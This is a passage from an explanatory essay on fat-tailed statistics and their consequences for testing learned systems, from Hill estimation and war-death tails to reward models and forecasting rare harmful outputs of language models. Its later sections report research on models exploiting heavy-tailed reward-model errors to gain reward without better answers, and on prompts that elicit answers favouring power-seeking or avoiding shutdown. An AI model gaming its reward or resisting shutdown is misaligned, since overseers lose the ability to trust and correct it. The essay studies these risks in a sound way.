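A small change makes the rule work on Cauchy data:

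θ ← θ + η · sign(x − θ).

A sample at one million now moves θ no further than a sample at 2. The updates cancel on average when half the samples fall on each side of θ, so θ approaches the median. With a suitable learning rate, the standard error of θ is about 0.03 after 10,000 samples.

Classifiers usually learn from labelled examples with a loss that has a similar effect. Let y be 1 for samples from the right-hand distribution and −1 for the others. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y(x − θ))), leads to the update

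θ ← θ − ηy/(1 + e^(y(x − θ))).

This step is always smaller than η, even for a huge sample on the wrong side of θ. A huge sample on the correct side hardly moves θ. The effects of the two classes cancel only at θ = 0, so θ settles there with both Cauchy and Gaussian data.

Piekniewski's concern is still partly justified, because a real classifier also learns how much weight to give x. The update for that weight is multiplied by x, so one huge sample on the wrong side can move the weight far from a good value. Developers can prevent this by limiting the size of each update, which is called clipping, or the range of the inputs, as image formats do for pixel values.

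Heavy-tailed losses can also mislead training, because developers normally choose the model with the lowest average loss on the training data, and a few extreme losses can make that average a poor guide. *Empirical risk minimization for heavy-tailed losses* (Brownlees, Joly and Lugosi, 2014) replaces the average with Catoni's robust estimate and chooses the model with the lowest estimate. The advantage is large when there are many models to compare. With 1,000 models and 10,000 cases, all the robust estimates are within 0.05 standard deviations of the true expected losses with 98 percent probability. If we assume only that the variance is finite, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that plain averages are within 2.2 standard deviations with the same probability.

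The method also improved results on heavy-tailed data in simulations by Brownlees and colleagues. As usual with Catoni's estimator, it needs a known upper limit on the variance of every model's loss. *Empirical Risk Minimization for Losses without Variance* (2023) develops a related theory, also based on Catoni's estimator, for losses whose variance does not exist.

### Learning the process behind the data

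Piekniewski proposes that models learn the process that generates the data. He argues that people cope with unfamiliar situations because they understand the mechanisms that produce them, and that different corner cases can share a mechanism. He therefore favours training networks to predict how a scene will change from moment to moment, rather than to label static images.

His analogy is a simple random number generator. One such generator produces the sequence 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, which looks haphazard. If we plot each number against the one before, the points fall on a few parallel lines, because each number is the remainder when five times the previous number, plus 3, is divided by 16. Anyone who finds this rule can predict the rest of the sequence exactly.

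The same approach can work when the data are fat-tailed. In the earlier example of a ball kicked towards an endless wall, someone who sees the angle of each kick can predict where the ball will land, because its distance along the wall is the distance to the wall multiplied by the tangent of the angle. They can work out the distance to the wall from a single kick. But their predictions are least precise in the tail. If the wall is one metre away, a kick at 89.9 degrees lands 573 metres along it, and an error of up to 0.05 degrees in measuring the angle could put the prediction anywhere from 382 to 1,146 metres.

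A network that learns a process still learns it from samples. Piekniewski accepts this, and describes his proposed system as one that "statistically learns world dynamics". But if a network could learn almost nothing from samples of fat-tailed data, it could not learn the process from them either. His remedy therefore depends on a weaker version of his argument, in which choosing what to learn from the samples matters more than how many there are.

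Weather forecasting provides some evidence, because learned weather models predict later states of the atmosphere from earlier ones. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested two of these models on land temperatures in 2022. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded every value from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and hour. Each system produced a set of forecasts to represent the range of possible outcomes. Between 39 and 45 percent of the records were hotter than every forecast from the leading European physics-based system, depending on how far ahead it forecast. For the two learned models, the figures were 9 to 17 percent and 11 to 21 percent.

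Earlier in 2026, Zhang and colleagues had found that learned models underestimate record heat compared with physics-based ones. Wessel and colleagues attribute much of this to the type of model tested. A model trained to minimise squared error forecasts the mean of the possible outcomes, which is less extreme than many of those outcomes. Zhang and colleagues compared such forecasts with a single run of a physics-based model, which does not average over outcomes. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) examined 178 tropical cyclones and found that two learned models in operational use improved on the physics-based forecasts by a larger proportion near cyclones than worldwide.

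These results are evidence that models trained on past data need not fail when conditions go beyond the local record. They are weaker evidence about fat tails, because heat extremes are thin-tailed. Wessel and colleagues found that a statistical correction based on Gaussian distributions predicted too many records, which suggests that even a Gaussian tail was too heavy. A record temperature in one place may also be ordinary in another, so the models could have learned from similar conditions elsewhere.

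The table shows which estimates each kind of fat tail damages. It includes rare failures because they cause difficulties even without a fat tail.

| Source of difficulty | Error rate to within one percentage point | Expected loss | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat-tailed input values | No damage: 18,400 independent cases are enough | No damage unless the loss grows with the input | Updates that chase a mean may never settle, but bounded updates can |
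| Many rare kinds of case | No damage if the test samples cases as they occur in use | No damage from the number of kinds alone | New kinds keep appearing, so errors fall slowly |
| Fat-tailed losses | No damage | Slow or no convergence, and no upper limit from the data alone | Average loss is a poor guide for choosing a model |
| Rare failures, no fat tail | No damage, but too coarse: a rate of 1 in 100,000 needs about 10 million cases for 10 percent relative accuracy | Large relative error, even if every failure costs the same | Few failures to learn from |

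## How can anyone tell that a tail is this fat?

How well a test can estimate the expected loss depends on the tail exponent α of the losses, which usually has to be estimated from data too. The losses have a finite variance if α is above 2 and a finite mean if it is above 1. The variance of a sample is always finite, so it cannot show whether α is above either threshold. Statisticians instead estimate α from the largest values in the sample and work out how wrong the estimate could be.

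### The Hill estimator

The statistician Bruce Hill published the best-known estimator of α in 1975. It uses a simple property of the Pareto distribution: among values X that exceed a level u, log(X/u) has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. Averaging these logarithms therefore gives an estimate of 1/α. The steps are:

1. Sort the n values from largest to smallest, X₁ ≥ X₂ ≥ ... ≥ Xₙ.
2. Choose k, the number of extreme values to use. The next value down, Xₖ₊₁, is the threshold.
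3. Divide each of the k largest values by the threshold and take the natural logarithm.
4. Average the k logarithms and take the reciprocal.

As a formula, with α̂ for the estimate,

1/α̂ = (1/k) · [log(X₁/Xₖ₊₁) + ... + log(Xₖ/Xₖ₊₁)].

Suppose the fire insurer's six largest claims in ten years were 40, 18, 12, 10, 9 and 8 million dollars. With k = 5, the threshold is 8 million, and the logarithms of the five larger claims divided by the threshold are 1.61, 0.81, 0.41, 0.22 and 0.12. Their average is 0.63, so α̂ is about 1.6.

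The standard deviation of an exponential quantity equals its mean, so the average of k logarithms has a relative standard error of 1/√k. The standard error of α̂ is therefore about α/√k. For the insurer this is about 0.7, which is too large for the estimate to be much use.

Even 50 extreme values may not be enough to settle whether the variance is finite. If k = 50 and α̂ = 2, the standard error is 0.28 and the 95 percent interval runs from about 1.45 to 2.55. The lower end implies an infinite variance and the upper end a finite one.

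The number of values needed depends on how close α is to the boundary. If α̂ is 1.8, it takes about 310 extreme values to put 2 outside the interval, or about 31,000 observations if only the top 1 percent of the data follow the power law. If α̂ is 1.9, it takes about 140,000 observations under the same assumption. If α̂ is 0.65, which is in the range that Chen and Wang cite for losses from cyber incidents, about 15 extreme values are enough to exclude a finite mean, provided that those values follow a power law.

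### How many values to use

If the data come from an exact Pareto distribution, using more of them always improves the estimate of the tail index α. *Fast Tail Index Estimation for Power Law Distributions in R* (2020) simulated 100,000 such values with α = 1.5, and the Hill estimate settled near 1.5 as k, the number of largest values used, increased.

Real data usually follow a power law only in the far tail, if at all. *Regression estimator for the tail index* (2017) describes the resulting trade-off, in which a small k gives the estimate a large variance and a large k is likely to bias it. In theory, the estimate converges to the true value if k grows without limit while k/n shrinks to zero, but this condition does not determine which k to use for a given sample. *Monte Carlo-based tail exponent estimator* (2012) points out that the best choice also depends on α, which is unknown.

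The standard error α/√k does not include this bias, so an interval can be narrow and wrong. A log-normal distribution with σ = 2 has a finite variance, but the Hill estimator would typically give these results for 10,000 draws from it:

| Extreme values used (k) | Typical estimate of α | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.06 | 0.99 to 1.12 |
| 100 | 1.47 | 1.19 to 1.76 |
| 10 | 1.80 | 0.69 to 2.92 |

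The first two intervals wrongly exclude a finite variance. The estimate rises steadily as k falls, which suggests that the tail has no constant exponent. Analysts look for such drift on a Hill plot, which shows the estimate for every k, and take a level stretch as a sign of a power law. But *Asymptotic Properties of the Partition Function and Applications in Tail Index Inference* (2013) warns against using Hill plots to establish that a tail is heavy, because the plots can mislead when the tail is light.

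The Hill estimator can also make an infinite variance look finite. *Levy-stable distributions revisited* simulated draws from stable distributions, which have infinite variance for every α below 2. When α was close to 2, the Hill estimate of α was much too high, and it could exceed 2 even when it used only the far tail. Such a distribution looks almost Gaussian near its centre, and its power law appears only far out, where there are few data.

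### Testing the fit

The Hill estimator returns a number whether or not the data follow a power law. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, therefore set out a fuller procedure:

1. **Choose a cutoff and fit the exponent.** The power law has to hold only above the cutoff. A common method is to try many cutoffs and keep the one above which the fitted distribution is closest to the data. For continuous data, their formula for the exponent is equivalent to the Hill estimator.
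2. **Test the fit.** The analyst simulates many data sets from the fitted power law and finds the share that fit worse than the real data do. If this share is 0.1 or less, the analyst rejects the power law.
3. **Compare alternatives.** A likelihood ratio shows whether the data are more probable under the power law or under another distribution, such as a log-normal or an exponential. If the ratio is close to even, the data do not favour either.

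They also tested an older method, which fits a straight line to a histogram with logarithmic scales on both axes. They simulated 10,000 values with a true tail exponent of 1.5. Their own estimator gave 1.50, while two versions of the histogram method gave 0.39 and 0.19. Anyone who relied on the histogram would have concluded that the mean was infinite, when in fact only the variance was. (Clauset and colleagues state exponents for the density, which are higher by 1.)

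They then applied the procedure to 24 data sets that people had conjectured to follow power laws. The data ruled out a power law in some cases and were consistent with one in others. They stress that data can usually show no more than consistency with a power law.

Passing the test is weak evidence when the sample is small, because the test then rarely rejects any distribution. A near-even likelihood ratio between a power law and a log-normal also doesn't settle whether the variance is finite. Clauset and colleagues note that fitted exponents typically imply an α between 1 and 2, where the power law has an infinite variance, but a log-normal that fits equally well has a finite one.

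### The dispute over networks

Researchers call a network scale-free if the number of links per node follows a power law. In *Scale-free networks are rare* (2019), Anna Broido and Aaron Clauset applied strict tests to nearly 1,000 networks. They found strong evidence of a power law in only a few, and for most networks a log-normal fitted as well or better.

Ivan Voitalov and colleagues replied in *Scale-free networks well done* (2019) that the tests demanded an unrealistically pure power law. They proposed a wider definition, which statisticians call regular variation:

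S(x) = ℓ(x) · x^(−α),

where ℓ is a function that changes more slowly than any power of x. One example is ℓ(x) = 1 + log x. With α = 1.5, a plot of this tail on logarithmic scales has a slope of −1.20 at x = 10 and −1.43 at x = 1,000,000. A strict test with enough data would reject a pure power law over that range, although the tail exponent is exactly 1.5. Using estimators that suit the wider definition, Voitalov and colleagues concluded that scale-free networks are not rare.

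The wider definition is more useful for deciding whether the variance is finite, because ℓ can affect the answer only when α is exactly 2. But it describes what happens as x grows without limit, so no finite sample can confirm that it holds. The estimators converge to the right exponent if the tail varies regularly, but a log-normal tail does not vary regularly. Broido and Clauset asked which simple formula best describes the observed data, so the two teams could reach opposite conclusions without either miscalculating.

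### Quantities with an upper limit

A node can't have more links than there are other nodes in its network, and the fire insurer's claims have a ceiling too. If every real quantity is bounded, its variance is finite, and asking whether a tail is fat enough to make the variance infinite may seem artificial.

But a distant limit makes little difference to samples of ordinary size, as with the cap of 10 billion dollars on the insurer's claims. A truncated Cauchy distribution is a more extreme example. Suppose we cut off a standard Cauchy distribution at B units on either side of the centre and rescale it so that the probabilities still add up to 1. Its variance is now

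B/arctan(B) − 1,

which is about 0.64B when B is large. With B equal to 1 million, the standard deviation is 798.

A sample of 10,000 draws from the original Cauchy distribution has only a 0.6 percent chance of containing a value beyond the cutoff. The other 99.4 percent of samples could equally have come from the truncated distribution. The average of 10,000 draws is more than ten units from the centre 5.7 percent of the time with the cutoff and 6.3 percent without it. The sample's standard deviation is typically about 120, far below the truncated distribution's true value of 798.

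The cutoff helps once the sample is large enough. With 100 million draws, the average has a standard error of 0.08, whereas without a cutoff it would be no more accurate than a single draw. So a cutoff is useful in practice if it is low enough for the sample to contain values near it.

### What can have an infinite variance in a learned system

Pass-or-fail scores, probabilities and ratings on a short fixed scale cannot have infinite variance because their values stay within a fixed range, and that range is narrow enough to matter even in small samples.

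Financial damage, injuries and deaths can behave as if their variance were infinite, because their upper limits may lie far beyond the recorded cases.

Changing the scale of a measurement can change how fat its tail is. A probability cannot fall below zero, but its logarithm has no lower limit. The logarithm of a Pareto loss has an exponential distribution, whose variance is finite even when the variance of the loss is not. A thin tail in a model's scores is therefore weak evidence about the tail of the damage its failures cause.

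### Scores from chatbot conversations

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, examined WildChat-1M, a collection of about a million conversations between people and chatbots. They used four main scores:

- the length of the response,
- its toxicity according to a separate classifier,
- the log-probability that a small language model would begin its response with one of 38 offensive words,
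- the average improbability of the response's tokens (words or parts of words) under the same model.

Tails can be compared by their hazard rate, which is the density divided by the survival function. It measures how likely a value that has reached a given level is to stop there. The hazard rate is constant for an exponential distribution and falls for a Pareto, where it equals α/x. If there is an upper limit, it rises steeply as values approach that limit. Near the top of the range, the hazard rate rose for all four scores. For length, toxicity and offensive words, it resembled that of a uniform distribution, which has a fixed upper limit, rather than that of a Pareto.

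Schwarzer and Niekum also used the ten highest of 5,000 scores to forecast the highest of 50,000, with a method that assumes an exponential tail. The method tends to overestimate even when the tail is exponential. For length and toxicity, the average overestimate was two to three times what an exponential tail would produce, which again suggests an upper limit. For average improbability it was about what an exponential tail would produce, and for offensive words it was less than half that.

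The case for an upper limit is therefore weaker for the offensive-word score. Schwarzer and Niekum reach this conclusion partly by splitting the forecast error into two parts, one for the curve of the visible tail and one for what happens further out. They acknowledge that the data do not determine the two parts separately. For length, the second part changes sign when they estimate the curve over a wider range of scores.

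The results varied with both sample size and the score used, so a single tail measurement cannot describe a whole system. As the smaller sample grew from 1,000 to 25,000 conversations, only the forecast error for average improbability moved towards the value expected for an exponential tail. When Schwarzer and Niekum summed the improbability of all the tokens in a response instead of averaging it, the typical forecast went from too high to too low. None of these scores measures harm, and the language model had only 0.6 billion parameters.

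### Errors in reward models

Developers often train a language model to produce responses that score highly on a reward model, which is a second model trained on human judgements. The reward model makes mistakes, so developers also penalise the language model for moving far from its original behaviour. They usually measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, in units called nats.

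*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A model could then obtain an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to its original behaviour and giving responses that are no better. Suppose rewards follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 and a minimum of 1. Rewards above 1 million have a probability of one in a billion. Raising that probability to one in a million increases the average reward by about 3, but moves the model only about 6 millionths of a nat from its original behaviour. If rewards were exponential with a mean of 1, the same increase in average reward would require a move of at least 1.6 nats.

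"Catastrophic Goodhart" reports tests for fat tails in two open reward models. The scores were approximately Gaussian when one model rated 30,000 sequences of random tokens and when the other, Starling 7B-alpha, rated 16,000 chatbot responses. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The Hill plot for these scores was near 0.20 in part of its range. If that figure is 1/α, as seems likely, α would be about 5 and the variance would be finite.

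Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, while the chatbot's average was 0.33. If the chatbot produced that sequence 1 percent of the time, its average reward would rise by only about 0.02, and its KL divergence from the original chatbot would be 13 nats.

These tests give little direct evidence about whether a variance is infinite. Kwa and colleagues call a tail heavy if it falls more slowly than every exponential, so even a clearly heavy tail could have a finite variance. They also acknowledge that a model with a limited input length can give only finitely many scores, and they call a distribution "effectively heavy-tailed" if a heavy-tailed model describes it well over a large enough range.

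Later work is broadly consistent with their measurements. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts, although the tails can become heavier when a model learns to exploit errors in the reward. Their theory covers tails that fall at least as fast as e^(−(x/K)^θ), up to a constant factor, for some positive K and θ. Every distribution with such tails has a finite variance.

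*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses the term "heavy tail" in a different sense. It scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and uses the term for cases in which many responses score close to 1. Because these scores are bounded, their variance is finite.

A light tail does not make selection by reward safe, either. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers a system that generates n answers and returns the one with the highest reward. Suppose rewards are Gaussian, with means μ_c for correct answers and μ_w for wrong ones, and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the highest reward among the wrong answers catches up with the highest among the correct ones at roughly

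n = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)²/(2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.25, this is about 3,000 answers. Generating many more would make the system less accurate, even though every reward has a finite variance.

### Records of AI incidents

Data on actual incidents come closer to the losses that matter, but the available records do not measure those losses on a suitable scale. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) groups about 265,000 news reports into 54,386 AI incidents and fits a power law with an exponent of about 2.53 to the number of reports per incident, which measures press coverage rather than harm. The fitted law has an infinite variance if this is the exponent of the density, which would make α 1.53, but a finite variance if it is the exponent of the survival function.

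The grouping method also affects this tail. An early, more permissive rule put over 260,000 reports into a single incident, while the largest incident under the final rule has 151. The program looked for matches among the 150 most similar reports in each of two searches, so the search limit may have helped to cut off the tail.

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates the severity of ten kinds of harm from 0 to 5. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a rating of 1 and only 10 have a rating of 5. The ratings rank incidents by severity but do not show how much worse one level is than another.

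The tail exponent depends on that missing information. Suppose the financial damage in all 1,498 incidents followed a Pareto distribution, and 10 of them exceeded the threshold for a rating of 5. If that threshold were 10 times the minimum damage, α would be about 2.2 and the variance would be finite. If it were 100 times the minimum, α would be about 1.1 and the variance would be infinite. Neither dataset can therefore provide a tail exponent for the harm that AI systems cause. Estimating one would require damage measured in money, injuries or deaths, with enough large losses to tell a power law from a log-normal.

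## Can the unseen tail be extrapolated from the seen one?

An analyst who knows the tail exponent of a set of losses can calculate how often losses larger than any on record should occur. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that models the largest values of a sample, extends this calculation to tails that are not exact power laws. These estimates are reliable only if the largest losses come from the same process as the moderately large ones.

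### The generalised Pareto distribution

Extreme value theory can work with excesses, the amounts by which values above a high threshold u exceed it. For a large class of distributions, the probability that an excess is larger than w approaches a single formula as u rises:

(1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ is a scale parameter and ξ (xi) is a shape parameter. The formula is the survival function of the generalised Pareto distribution, and at ξ = 0 it becomes the exponential e^(−w/σ). Pickands proved the result in the 1970s, as did Balkema and de Haan.

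The hazard rate helps to explain why so many distributions share this limit. Let a(x) be one divided by the hazard rate. For an exponential distribution a(x) is constant, for a Pareto it is x/α, and for a uniform distribution with upper limit B it is B − x. All three are straight lines. For many other distributions, the slope of a(x) settles at some constant ξ far out in the tail, so a(u + v) is close to σ + ξv, where σ = a(u). The logarithm of the survival function falls at the rate 1/a(x), which gives

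log[S(u + w)/S(u)] ≈ −∫ dv/(σ + ξv) from 0 to w = −(1/ξ) · log(1 + ξw/σ).

Taking the exponential of both sides gives the generalised Pareto formula.

A positive ξ means a power-law tail with exponent α = 1/ξ, so the variance is infinite if ξ is 1/2 or more, and the mean is infinite if ξ is 1 or more. A negative ξ means that the values have an upper limit. Exponential, Gaussian and log-normal tails all have ξ = 0, but this may not be apparent from a log-normal sample. The earlier Hill estimates for log-normal draws correspond to a ξ between 0.56 and 0.94.

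To extrapolate, the analyst picks a threshold, fits ξ and σ to the excesses, and extends the curve. The level that losses exceed R times more rarely than they exceed u is

u + σ(R^ξ − 1)/ξ.

For an exact power law, the loss level exceeded R times less often than u is u multiplied by R^(1/α). A level exceeded a hundred times less often is therefore about 21.5 times as high if α is 1.5, but only about 6.3 times as high if α is 2.5. The fire insurer's once-in-ten-years claim is about 24 million dollars, so its once-in-a-thousand-years claim would be about 524 million if α is 1.5 and 153 million if α is 2.5. If the analyst estimates an α of 2 from fifty extreme values, the 95 percent interval for α corresponds to multipliers from 6 to 24.

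### The shadow mean of war deaths

If the fitted ξ is 1 or more, the extrapolated mean is infinite, which is impossible for a quantity with a physical ceiling. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, propose a way to combine such a fit with a ceiling. They call the result the shadow mean, because it includes losses that the sample is too small to show. The method has four steps:

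1. Choose a lower threshold L and a ceiling H.
2. Replace each loss Y by Z = L − H · log[(H − Y)/(H − L)]. This hardly changes losses far below H, but Z grows without limit as Y approaches H.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the transformed values.
4. Transform the fitted distribution back to the original scale and calculate its mean, which the ceiling makes finite.

They applied it to 565 conflicts between the years 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people. They first scaled each death toll to the 2015 world population of 7.2 billion, which they also used as the ceiling on a conflict's death toll. Above a threshold of 145,000 scaled deaths, the fit gave ξ = 1.59 with a standard error of 0.13. This corresponds to a tail exponent of about 0.63, so the mean would be infinite without the ceiling.

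The conflicts above the threshold averaged 17.7 million scaled deaths, while Cirillo and Taleb report a shadow mean of 36.9 million, about twice as high. At other thresholds between 50,000 and 1 million, the shadow mean was 1.85 to 2.88 times the observed mean. Death tolls are often very uncertain (estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China run from 8 to 36 million), but ξ hardly changed when Cirillo and Taleb drew each toll at random from its range of estimates. It also stayed above 1 in more than 99 percent of samples with up to a tenth of the larger conflicts removed.

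The shadow mean is much less certain than ξ. Putting the published values of ξ and σ into Cirillo and Taleb's formula gives about 30.5 million rather than 36.9 million. With σ fixed, moving ξ from the low end of its 95 percent interval to the high end raises the result from about 15 million, which is below the sample average, to 54 million.

The result also depends on the shape we assume for the tail near the ceiling, where there are no data. The transformation in step 2 is one such assumption. Cutting the fitted tail off at 7.2 billion and rescaling the rest gives about 21 million, while treating every value beyond the ceiling as exactly 7.2 billion gives about 34 million.

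In the published fit, roughly 60 percent of the shadow mean comes from wars that would kill a larger share of humanity than any on record. The worst so far, China's Three Kingdoms war in the third century, killed about 19 percent. The case for a mean well above the sample average therefore depends mostly on wars that have never happened. It could still be right, because a typical sample from such a fat tail underestimates the mean, but the factor of two only illustrates how large the gap could be.

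### Has war declined?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined, and that the "long peace" since 1945 is part of that decline. Taleb replied in 2012 that the long peace was a statistical illusion. Pinker answered in *Fooled by Belligerence* that his book already contained 21 pages on reading too much into trends in war and a dozen on the thick tail of war sizes. The online magazine This View of Life (2012) covered the exchange three years before Cirillo and Taleb published their analysis of the 565 conflicts.

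Cirillo and Taleb argue mainly from waiting times. Conflicts with more than 5 million deaths, not scaled for population, have come on average 93 years apart. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of a 60-year gap is 52 percent, so 60 years without one is no evidence of a decline. Cirillo and Taleb say that present data are evidence neither for nor against a structural change, but they also conclude that humanity has been "as violent as usual" for 500 years. The second claim is stronger, and a failure to detect a trend in such rare events does not establish it.

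The answer also depends on whether deaths should be scaled by population. *No peace in our time?*, a forum post, points out that the per-capita data imply a war as deadly as one killing 10 million people today about every 37 years. None has occurred since the Second World War, unless one accepts the highest estimate for Korea. If such wars arrived at random, a 70-year gap would occur about 15 percent of the time. The post concludes that the analysis fails to disprove the long peace, but doesn't claim that this failure proves the long peace is real.

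*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) provides a more direct test, using 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Battle deaths in the larger wars fit a power law with a tail exponent of 0.53, again low enough for an infinite mean. Large wars (at least 26,625 battle deaths) began every 6.2 years on average up to 1939 and every 12.8 years from 1940.

Clauset kept the dates of the wars but drew their sizes at random from the whole record, so the simulations had no underlying trend toward peace. About 62 percent of the simulated histories still contained a period at least as long and as quiet as the one after 1940. If wars continued at the postwar rate, the quiet would have to last about another hundred years before we could distinguish it from luck.

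Clauset accepts that 95 wars give the test little power. The result rules out a dramatic change in the process that produces wars, but not a moderate one. He also acknowledges substantial evidence for a real trend from other sources, such as mechanisms that make war less likely. Spagat notes in a talk on the dispute that Pinker's book covers many other kinds of violence, so much of it would stand even if its claim about war were wrong.

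### Forecasting a language model's worst response

The record of wars contains some catastrophes, but a safety test of a language model may contain no failures, leaving no failure data to fit. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) avoids this problem by measuring how close each query came to causing a failure.

Language models choose their outputs partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal a thousand times and a harmful answer once. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability, p, as the probability that one sampled output shows the unwanted behaviour. They then convert p into a score:

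ψ = −log(−log p).

The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit. It is −2.63 when p is one in a million, 0.37 when p is a half, and 4.6 when p is 99 percent.

The forecast assumes that the scores have an exponential upper tail, so that log S(ψ) is close to a straight line, aψ + b, with a negative slope a. The steps are:

1. Calculate the scores of the m queries in the evaluation set.
2. Take the ten highest. The i-th highest stands for a level that a share i/m of all queries exceed.
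3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of these shares as a function of the scores, by least squares.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries in deployment. The forecast score is −(log n + b)/a.
5. Convert this score back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

Suppose an evaluation set of 1,000 queries gives the first two rows of this table. The last two rows continue the line:

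| Rarity of the query | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 1.7% |

Someone who ran each of the 1,000 queries once would probably see no failures, but the forecast is that 100,000 queries would include one that fails about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues offer a loose argument for the exponential tail. They compare searching through more queries for the worst one to training a model for longer. The logarithm of a language model's average loss tends to fall steadily as the logarithm of training effort grows. They present this comparison as intuition and rely mainly on their test results.

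For most of these tests, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. The team usually chose one specific sentence containing harmful information as the unwanted behaviour, because its probability can be computed exactly without repeated sampling. They tested two versions of Claude from 2024 and their base models, drawing evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

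The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and too low 34 percent of the time. As a baseline, the team fitted a Gaussian to all the scores, which amounts to treating −log p as log-normal. Its forecasts were too low 72 percent of the time, because ordinary queries dominated the fit and they provide little information about the worst ones.

The straight line missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, and the baseline by 2.4. If the 1.7 average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent that fell within one order of magnitude, the other 28 percent must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. At 10,000 deployment queries, increasing the evaluation set from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the average error from 2.15 to 1.29 orders of magnitude.

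The same line also gives two other forecasts. One is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50 percent, when no query in the evaluation set exceeds it. The average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.7 for the baseline. The other is the chance of at least one failure in deployment, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)...(1 − pₙ). This can be high even if each query is very unlikely to fail. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent. Forecasts of this chance were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

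Testing for a single sentence can miss other wordings of the same harmful information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 outputs per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key word anywhere in the answer. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed one half.

They also generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the baseline. Forecasts matter most for questions where no prompt in the evaluation set had pushed this probability above one half, and there the gap was narrower, at 0.14 against 0.18. A model's answers to invented multiple-choice questions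 may also differ from what it does in an open-ended task.

All these forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the evaluation queries, but real attackers adapt to what works. The tests also covered deployments of at most a few hundred thousand queries, while popular models handle billions a day.

### Why the forecasts usually err on the high side

Schwarzer and Niekum analysed the errors of this method. They identify two assumptions that together are sufficient for it to work. The upper tail of the scores must be close to exponential, and the evaluation set must be large enough to reach that part of the tail. They then show that, in large samples,

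forecast − actual maximum ≈ rank term + curvature term − occupancy term.

The **rank term** is positive on average even when the tail is perfectly exponential, because the method treats the highest of m scores as the level that one query in m exceeds. For an exponential tail with scale σ, the highest score averages 0.58σ above that level, while the tenth highest averages 0.05σ above the level that ten in m exceed. The fitted line therefore makes scores rise too fast as the share of queries shrinks. The method also fits the logarithms of the shares to the scores and then inverts the line to predict scores, which makes the predicted rise even faster whenever the points scatter.

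Schwarzer and Niekum calculate the average overestimate when the line uses ten scores:

| Deployment size relative to the evaluation set | Average overestimate of the highest score |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.28σ |
| 10 times | 0.79σ |
| 100 times | 1.53σ |
| 1,000 times | 2.26σ |

A million simulated forecasts agreed closely with these figures. In the earlier example, σ is 0.18, and the true one-in-100,000 probability is 1.7 percent if the tail is exactly exponential. The average forecast score would correspond to 5.9 percent. The rank term helps explain why only a third of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low, and for a safety test it is better to overestimate the risk than to underestimate it.

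The **curvature term** measures how far the tail departs from an exponential. If the hazard rate rises, as it does when scores approach an upper limit, the line overestimates even more. If the hazard rate falls, as it does for a power law, the true scores grow faster than the line, which reduces or eliminates the forecast's safety margin. For power laws and bounded scores, the approximation also omits errors that do not shrink as the evaluation set grows.

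A small departure from an exponential tail can matter. If we start from the one-in-1,000 query in the example and keep the same scale there, the one-in-100,000 probability is 1.7 percent for the exponential, but it would be 0.4 percent with a ξ of −0.2 and 8.8 percent with a ξ of 0.2. Ten scores are too few to tell these values apart, because an estimate of ξ from ten excesses has a standard error of about 0.3.

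The **occupancy term** appears when a rare cluster of failures is absent from the evaluation set but present in deployment. If the cluster makes up a share ε of queries, the probability of this happening with m evaluation queries and N deployment queries is about

e^(−mε) · (1 − e^(−Nε)).

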